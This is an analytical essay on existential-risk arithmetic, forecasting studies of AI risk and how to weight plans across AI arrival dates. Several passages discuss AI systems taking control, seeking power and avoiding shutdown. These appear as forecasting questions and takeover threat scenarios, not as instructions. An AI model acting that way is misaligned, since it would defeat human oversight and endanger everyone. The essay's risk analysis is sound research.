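The effect also appears with less extreme numbers. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible expects humanity to last 5,500 years on average. That average matches a steady annual risk of 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

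The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, made the case with deliberately low probabilities. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of near-zero risk and, if people prevent one catastrophe, only a 10% chance that they avoid all the others before reaching that state. These assumptions divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by 100. Bentham's Bulldog used an estimate by Bostrom of 10⁵² possible future lives, and dividing a number that large by 100 makes little practical difference.

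The commenter mhendric replied that this answer makes the case for reducing existential risk harder to accept. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The new argument also includes the claim that the same technology could eliminate almost every other risk, which people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject. Another commenter, Arepo, pointed out that expected payoffs often fall as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason for astronomical rewards to be an exception.

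The averaging argument defeats the assumption of constant risk, but it does not show that the danger will probably end. In the example above, the low-risk case accounts for 96% of the expected gain but has only a 10% probability. A government planning for the next two centuries should mostly prepare for the danger to continue. Thorstad's case is strongest here, because nobody has described a route to safety in enough detail to justify assuming that risk will fall. Rethink Priorities quotes Shulman as giving civilisation more than a 50% chance of reaching a robust state. Thorstad says he calls the arguments for a fall in risk "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how weak they are and what probability to assign.

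His critics have a stronger case that this century's risk deserves attention. Even a 1% credence that later risk will fall to one in a million per century makes eliminating today's 20% risk worth about 2,000v. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to be almost certain that risk will never fall so far, or refuse to let small probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do. Bernard noted that some alternatives to maximising expected value give such probabilities less weight.

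### Whether faster growth ends the danger sooner

Economic growth could reduce risk without help from AI. In a 2020 model, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to pay more for protection. Risk would first rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

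Thorstad considered this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he had several objections. In the 2020 model, risk came from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pandemics mainly blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could direct one towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on safety because each would rather let others pay.

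Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model in 2024 so that technology creates the risk. In the simplest version, each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and society passes through the levels in order. Moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the total hazard from that stretch, even though the worst years come sooner. If progress stops while any hazard remains, a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

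This helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. To explain why it might, they added a planner who can sacrifice some consumption for safety:

hazard rate = δ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest possible consumption, and x is the fraction of that consumption the planner allows. The constant δ sets the overall level of danger, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, so that a society can become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further gains on safety. Second, as people get richer, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough that the planner keeps increasing spending on safety. Standard economic estimates support the second condition, but the first is an assumption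 about technology, and Thorstad's point about dangerous safety research is a reason to doubt it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrated the model with a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all human-made dangers. Leaping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the hazard falls slowly. Their formula gives a long-run decline of 0.4% a year, which halves the hazard about every 170 years. With these numbers, growth alone would take many centuries to end the danger, and ending it sooner would require something else, such as safe AI.

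The benefit of speed is less certain when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Suppose progress doubles in speed. If the hazard is proportional to speed, it is twice as high for half as long, so the total hazard stays the same. If the hazard grows with the square of speed, it is four times as high for half as long, so the total doubles.

A planner who responds well can change this. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with their illustrative values, a brief acceleration lowers total risk once people are already sacrificing consumption for safety, unless the hazard grows at least as fast as the fifth power of speed. But they assume that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring sewage for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to have for itself.

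They also assume that policy is optimal. Shulman's main criticism of the 2020 model, quoted in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was that it treats safety policy as a single decision made by the whole world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed the danger of having no optimal policy response with an example in which safety institutions improve independently of technology. The hazard rate is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever if technology grows as (1 + t)⁰·⁵, but no chance if it grows as (1 + t)¹·⁵. AI development would resemble the second case if companies kept speeding up while laws and inspections did not.

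In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took this as an argument against slowing down. But a positive rate can be lower than the current one, and the result concerns technology as a whole, not AI alone.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that risk may be low now and peak later, in which case stagnation might be safer. Ord's figures fit this fairly well. Humanity could face the state risks in his table for about 3,500 years before they added up to his 10% risk from AI, although permanent stagnation would still eventually be fatal.

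### What could go wrong after the first safe system

Multiplying the chance that AGI arrives by the risk on arrival leaves out any danger from AI after a safe system exists. Other developers will build their own systems, and the first developer will build successors. If each of 20 later systems has an independent 1% chance of permanently taking control, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. In the 2022 answer to Lifland's question, AGI arrives and goes well in about half of all futures. If later systems ruined one in ten of those futures, the total risk from AI would rise from 50% to 55%.

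Safe systems might prevent this by helping people align the next ones. If the risk from each new system is half the risk from the one before, starting at 1%, the total stays below 2% however many follow. The danger ends only if risk falls quickly enough from one system to the next, and building the first safe system doesn't guarantee that. *AGI and Lock-In*, a report cited by Rethink Priorities, suggests that a dominant aligned AI could probably resist misaligned rivals. But an aligned AI might not become dominant if making it safe also makes it less capable than systems built with fewer precautions.

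AI could also prevent extinction by making a tyranny permanent. AI police that can enforce a weapons ban for billions of years could keep a dictator in power for just as long. The risk of extinction might then be close to zero, but the regime could itself be the existential catastrophe, and its stability would prolong the loss.

Less extreme security measures involve the same trade-off. Suppose that worldwide surveillance would remove a 5% risk of extinction but create a 10% risk of permanent tyranny. The surveillance would raise the expected value of the future only if a future under tyranny were worth more than half as much as a free one.

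Danger can also continue when every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. Suppose 1,000 organisations have AI systems that could design a pathogen capable of permanently destroying civilisation, and each organisation has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing one each year. The combined risk is about 1% a year, or 63% over a century.

That risk ends only if defences against pathogens keep up with new weapons, or if somebody stops people from using those weapons. Bernard thought that present evidence couldn't settle whether defence will keep up, and that stopping every attacker might require more surveillance than people would accept. A government that could monitor all 1,000 organisations would also have much of what it needs to stay in power permanently, so other institutions would need the power to inspect its AI systems and remove its leaders.

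## Why predictions that resolve early are worth more

Nobody yet knows whether defences will keep up with new weapons, or whether the first safe AI system will help people build others. Evidence may eventually settle both questions, but if much of the danger comes in the next few decades, the answers could arrive too late to help. Forecasters say a question resolves when its answer becomes known, and the date it resolves can matter as much as the answer.

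### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they learn the answer to a question first. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a safeguard would halve it but cost as much as 3 percentage points of risk are worth avoiding. Adopting the safeguard now removes 5 points of risk at a cost equivalent to 3, for a net gain of 2.

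Now suppose a test will show the risk to be either 18% or 2%, with equal odds. If it is 18%, the safeguard removes 9 points and the net gain is 6. If it is 2%, the safeguard removes only 1 point, so people should do without it and gain nothing. People who learn the answer before they decide gain 3 points on average instead of 2, so the test is worth 1 point.

This assumes that none of the risk comes before the answer does. If 40% of it does, a safeguard adopted after the answer can halve only the remaining 60%. If the total risk is 18%, the safeguard then removes 5.4 percentage points, for a net gain of 2.4. The average gain from waiting is then 1.2 points, which is less than the gain from acting now.

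| Plan | Net gain if the risk is 18% | Net gain if it is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Wait, with no risk before the answer | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait, with 40% of the risk before the answer | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Act now, then drop the safeguard if the risk is 2% | 6 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The last row is for a safeguard that people can abandon, where 40% of the cost also comes before the answer. The late test is still worth 0.6 points because people have not yet decided whether to keep the safeguard.

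With these numbers, waiting beats acting now only if less than 22% of the risk comes during the wait. Even an infallible prediction of whether the catastrophe will happen would not be worth waiting for if more than about 57% of the risk came during that time.

The test's result must also be able to change the decision. This safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 6%. If the test could only show a risk of 8% or 12%, people would adopt the safeguard either way, and the test would be worth nothing however early it came. So when much of the risk comes early, a prediction is useful only if it resolves before the decisions it informs, and its value depends on how far it would move the estimate.

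### The search for informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, usually along one path to disaster with stages in 2030, 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a path that branches on whether each event happens and shows how the risk changes on each branch.

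The team turned these suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, while five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The team then asked the same superforecasters and 11 experts for more careful forecasts on the most promising questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

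For each question, respondents gave the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of the extinction risk if the answer was "yes". The team calls its score "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a person's beliefs and not the gain to a decision. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. If q is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates of the risk after a "yes" and a "no", then

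score = 1 − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p)

A score of 100% means the answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction, and a score of zero means it would remove none. The test that shows a risk of either 18% or 2% scores 12%, while the one that shows either 12% or 8% scores 0.7%.

These are the average scores for the questions that did best with either group:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
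|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the global response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
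| Experts say that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts' top two were about alignment. The groups could also draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters less worried, probably because the latter would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

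The study's questions for 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, according to the superforecasters' ratings. People on those sites often choose questions because the events matter in themselves, so the popular questions are easy to beat on this measure.

The rankings are fragile. The superforecasters' top question for 2030, about people losing access to money or voting, ranked first because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The one-minute filter may also have discarded good questions. As a check, the team kept two questions chosen at random from the bottom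 half. The experts ranked one of them, on whether AI systems would buy goods and services on their own, second among the 2030 questions.

One result counts against relying on early questions. The experts' average score was 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for those due later, a statistically significant difference. An answer from 2070 should reveal more about 2100 than an answer from 2030. But the score doesn't account for how much of the danger has passed by the time the answer arrives. An expert who expects most of the risk to come before 2050 could learn a lot from an answer in 2070, when few decisions would be left to make.

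Several weak questions can also be more useful together than separately. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under every combination of answers to four top questions, two resolving by 2030 and two by 2050. Their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

### Why early answers would not settle the dispute

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would bring opposing groups closer together. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One group had 11 AI risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other had 11 people concerned about AI risk, whom the researchers found mainly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

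The participants read background material, debated online and tried to summarise each other's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, so a permanent AI takeover that people survived would not count.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case fairly well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

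The best question for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap in each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, one person put the risk at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

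A "yes" would raise the concerned participant's estimate to 30.5% and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%, while the sceptic's would stay close to 0.2% either way. The gap between them would widen to about 30 points after a "yes" or narrow to about 19 after a "no". The pair's combined forecasts put the chance of a "yes" at 22%, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, or 5%. Most of this expected narrowing comes from the concerned side becoming slightly less worried if nothing alarming turns up.

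The effect is this small partly for a mathematical reason. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1% without contradicting themselves. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found those abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

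Some much-discussed questions had no effect on the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each question, and poor wording may explain some of the zero scores. One question on whether AI models would seek resources and self-preservation in experiments scored zero, although both groups thought such behaviour mattered.

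Among the questions due by 2030, each group learned most from whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, the most useful question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. But these questions depend on other people finding better evidence by 2030, and they don't identify that evidence. The answer to the question about alignment researchers would also widen the gap between the median pair by about 10% on average, because most sceptics would ignore it.

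The groups were much closer over longer periods. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. These outcomes included AI causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable for most people. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

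Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger will come. It is hard to say how much, because the survey both lengthened the period and widened the range of outcomes. The wider range isn't the whole explanation, since the concerned group still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. The difference in dates also affects which predictions each group can use. A question that resolves in 2070 would come 25 years after the concerned group expects humans to lose their leading role, but nearly four centuries before the sceptics expect it.

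### Whether early accuracy identifies the better forecasters

Questions that resolve early might also help people decide whose long-run estimates to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The count seems to treat different dates for the same question as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

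Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
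| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecast for climate technology was less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

These results do not show whose existential-risk estimates to believe. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

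That doesn't prove that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for long-run risk. The 38 questions gave only a limited measure of accuracy, and the participants' scores were close together. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, so simple rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters. A test that rewards people for expecting continuity is weak evidence of who would foresee a break in the trend, which is what the two sides disagree about.

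The four AI results seem more relevant. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios in the table. But all four partly reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

It is also evidence about how fast AI is improving, not about how dangerous it will be. The superforecasters in the tournament gave low estimates mostly because they believed AGI would be unlikely to cause extinction even if it arrived. So a superforecaster could accept that AI was coming sooner than expected and still put the risk far below the experts' estimates.

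More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much weight one side's estimates for 2100 should get if that side turns out to be mostly right about 2030. The 2030 results would also come very late for anyone who expects much of the danger in the early 2030s.

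### If the danger arrives suddenly

Early indicators may be little help in predicting a sudden transition. AI systems might seem safe and manageable until one becomes capable enough to take control, and the years before that would look much the same whether or not catastrophe was coming.

Years without a warning would still be some evidence against danger if some paths to catastrophe would have produced one. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, with half of it from gradual paths and half from sudden ones. Half of the gradual catastrophes would produce a warning by 2030, and none of the sudden ones would. In futures without a catastrophe, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. If 2030 passes without a warning, the total risk falls to about 17%. If there is a warning, it rises to 38%.

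The fall in the first case comes entirely from the gradual paths. The risk from sudden ones rises slightly, from 10% to 11.5%, because the lack of a warning has ruled out some of the other futures. Cutting back on protection against a sudden takeover in response to the quiet years would therefore be a mistake. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration expected to be only slightly reassured if METR found none of the dangerous abilities by 2030, with a median estimate of about 23% instead of 25%.

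Some useful indicators don't involve an AI system misbehaving. The concerned group also learned a lot from whether researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment and whether major powers would go to war. A solution would cut the median estimate from 25% to 2%, and a war would raise it to 40%. These events affect how well prepared people are, so they matter even if the transition gives no warning.

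A warning can also reduce the danger by prompting people to act. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried if testers found the abilities in METR's question by 2030, because it would mean the tests worked and governments might respond. Others would be more worried because powerful AI would seem closer. The belief scores average over these responses, but a government deciding whether to pay for the tests needs to know what it could do with a positive result.

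A government also needs enough time to act on a warning sign. The second-best question for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups saw such a fall as a likely sign that AI had begun to improve itself. If so, a government that waited for the sign before designing its safeguards might have only weeks to put them in place.

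## Whether to plan mainly for early AI

Safeguards that must be in place before any warning have to be ready for a date nobody knows. It seems natural to prepare for the date when AI is most likely to arrive, but effort can do far more good in some futures than in others. Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be the true one. The weight that a possible arrival date deserves in a plan is then

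weight = probability that AI arrives at that time × leverage if it does

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, within five years, and an 80% chance of arriving later. Suppose also that one more researcher preparing for early AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points if AI comes early, while one more preparing for later AI would lower it by 0.01 points if AI comes later. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of its scenario gives expected reductions of 0.020 and 0.008 points, so the next researcher should prepare for early AI, even though it is only a quarter as likely as later AI.

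If the leverage of early work is 0.03 instead of 0.10 and everything else stays the same, the weight of early arrival falls to 0.006, and the next researcher should prepare for later AI. The break-even leverage is 0.04, because later arrival is four times as likely and early work needs four times the leverage of later work to make up for that.

Some work helps no matter when AI arrives. A researcher who could lower the risk by 0.03 points in either case would be worth more than both specialists.

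### The likeliest date, the riskiest date and the date to plan for

The most likely arrival date, the date that carries the most risk and the date to plan for can all be different, as in this invented example:

| AI arrives | Chance | Risk of catastrophe if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk | Leverage of one more researcher, in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.10 | 0.0150 |
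| 2032–2036 | 25% | 36% | 9.0% | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
| 2037–2041 | 32% | 20% | 6.4% | 0.02 | 0.0064 |
| After 2041 | 28% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.0028 |

AI is most likely to arrive in 2037–2041, but arrival in 2032–2036 contributes the most risk, and one more researcher would do the most good by preparing for arrival in 2027–2031.

Leverage depends on how much of the risk people can remove, so high risk doesn't guarantee high leverage. If AI that arrived next year would almost certainly cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did, next year could contribute a lot of risk and still deserve almost no weight in planning.

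### The case for early arrival

People who favour planning for early AI usually first point out that few people work on AI safety now, and that many more will have joined them if AI takes another fifteen years. Institutions are also immature, with no binding international agreement on advanced AI and few officials who have had to deal with it. The risk given arrival is probably higher if AI comes early, so there may be more risk to remove. In the forecast above, it fell from 60% in the late 2020s to 50% after 2040. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028, while people who start in 2035 could still help prepare for AI that arrives in 2040.

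*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) models the argument about neglect. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, its difficulty might lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years improves the chance of a solution about as much as going from 100 to 200. The chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one more researcher-year is roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the answer. A problem that comes early gets less total work, which makes each additional researcher-year more valuable.

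This could explain the tenfold difference in leverage in the first example. Suppose other people will put 10 researcher-years into the early problem and 100 into the later one, and the two are equally hard. A funder with 30 more researcher-years should bring the totals as close as possible to the ratio of the probabilities:

| Chance that AI comes early | Funder's researcher-years for early AI | For later AI |
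|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 30 |
| 10% | 4 | 26 |
| 15% | 11 | 19 |
| 20% | 18 | 12 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 |

Early AI gets more than half the budget if its probability is above about 18%. The funder usually divides the money because leverage falls as a problem gets more attention. At a probability of 20%, the first researcher-year for early AI is worth two and a half times as much as the first for later AI, but after 18 researcher-years on early AI and 12 on later AI, the next one is worth the same on either.

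Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within 20 years, by about 2035, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that the later problem would get ten times as much work, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the near problem because people could see it more clearly. Multiplying them gives

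0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so a unit of direct work on the near problem was about three times as valuable.

The answer is very uncertain. Using the lowest estimate for every input gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If one more unit were worth 1/√x instead of 1/x, the factor of ten would shrink to about 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

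### What people can do with more time

Effort can go to things other than direct research, and Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* asked which kinds of work are best done early. He described people as nearsighted about time, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have switched to another kind, or would have done the work anyway. He thought doing specific research decades too soon could easily cut its value to less than a tenth.

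Other work is more valuable early. Correcting a field's direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Earlier training is useful for more years. Work that brings in more people or money can compound, and Ord thought an hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, though he was less sure how many years that required.

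He concluded that people should mostly build general capacity first and do specific research later. But at the time he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. Someone who expects AI much sooner has less time to benefit from building capacity, and can see the problem more clearly.

Cotton-Barratt included this kind of growth in another model. It assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that adding 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, the extra 1% is worth the same whether AI comes in 10 years or 50. Planning for early AI therefore no longer has an advantage from the shorter time left for future work, and the comparison depends on how much work people have already done.

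The median estimate from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the near one, so a unit of effort increased the near problem's total by three times as large a percentage. Multiplying by the odds gives

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He tentatively favoured more work on early AI.

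### What the future is worth if people prevent a takeover

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned the case for planning mainly for early AI in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), a research note they described as rough. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

They granted that early AI is more neglected and carries a higher risk of takeover. But later dates give people time to understand the problem and build up resources. They put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which would increase its resources two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. AI progress would probably also be slower after research is automated, so institutions would have more warning and more help from AI systems that people can still control.

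The consideration they thought others had neglected was the value of the future that people save by preventing a takeover. Stopping AI from seizing power achieves much less if a small group of people then seizes it instead. They therefore separated two ways of doing good:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of such a future multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

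To compare the value of the future at each date, they assumed that nearly all of that value depends on reaching a near-best outcome. Each of them then estimated the chance of avoiding each of four obstacles, given that there was no AI takeover and that the obstacles above it in the table had been avoided.

| Estimate | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
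| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

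Taylor and MacAskill both put the highest value on preventing a takeover in 2035. That would be worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 54% more on MacAskill's. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the value for 2035 would still be much higher.

The first row shows why the middle date does best. Taylor put the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate every rival) at 85% in 2027, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. If the country gained one, she thought the risk of a coup would fall from 22% to 10% and then 7% over those dates. But she thought China's chance of such an advantage would rise from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and if China had one, she put the chance of extreme concentration of power at 50%. The combined risk from the two countries is therefore lowest in 2035.

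Suppose someone could lower takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if AI came in 2027, or by one point if it came in 2035. Leverage is higher for 2027 on Taylor's estimates and very slightly higher for 2035 on MacAskill's. These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, work aimed at 2027 would have to remove about 2.6 times as much risk as work aimed at 2035 to deserve equal weight on Taylor's numbers, and about 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

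Their advice depended on what a person had to offer. They thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately should probably focus on early AI, because skilled people would be the scarce resource. They advised funders to focus on AI arriving closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control.

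For work on the quality of the future, they tentatively favoured dates more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover then. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. But they weren't sure that people could achieve the same improvement at the later date, because the AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers came to lead the field.

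### How firm the estimates are

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and moral reflection, where Taylor called her numbers "illegible guesses". Without those two rows, the advantage shrinks to about 4% on her estimates and 6% on MacAskill's. Halving Taylor's estimate of the chance that Chinese dominance leads to extreme concentration of power would also raise the chance of avoiding such concentration in 2045 from about 73% to 85%.

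MacAskill and Taylor had expected later dates to rank highest until they considered China's growing influence. They said that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could have ranked 2027 first. Forethought presents the concept as more important than the numbers. Planners should count the value of what they save as well as the risk they remove, even if they reject every estimate in the table.

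One forum commenter, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, argued that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI helps less if AI comes early. The commenter also argued that people can target early work more precisely because they know which companies and methods matter. The commenter doubted that work on the quality of the future has more leverage at later dates, but was very uncertain.

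Transfer can change which work a plan should favor. In the first example, with the leverage of early work at 0.03, later work was ahead by 0.008 to 0.006. If work on early AI would also lower the risk by 0.005 when AI comes late, its total value would rise to 0.010, putting it ahead of later work again.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his March essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) rejected the choice between short and long timelines. He forecast when AI would be able to take over the world if misaligned and would be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away.

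He gave two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and nobody can be confident that their own side sees the evidence more clearly. The second is that many of those people have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of short timelines, gave 2030 as his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ended after 2050.

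Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Kokotajlo's distribution as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Under the weighting rule, the current term deserves more weight than the next if its leverage is more than 1.25 times as high.

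Ord warned that uncertainty does not allow a minister to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He also warned against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expected it to last until the events were almost here. He wanted governments to do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspected that people already working on AI safety might have gone beyond hedging against early AI and be betting on it.

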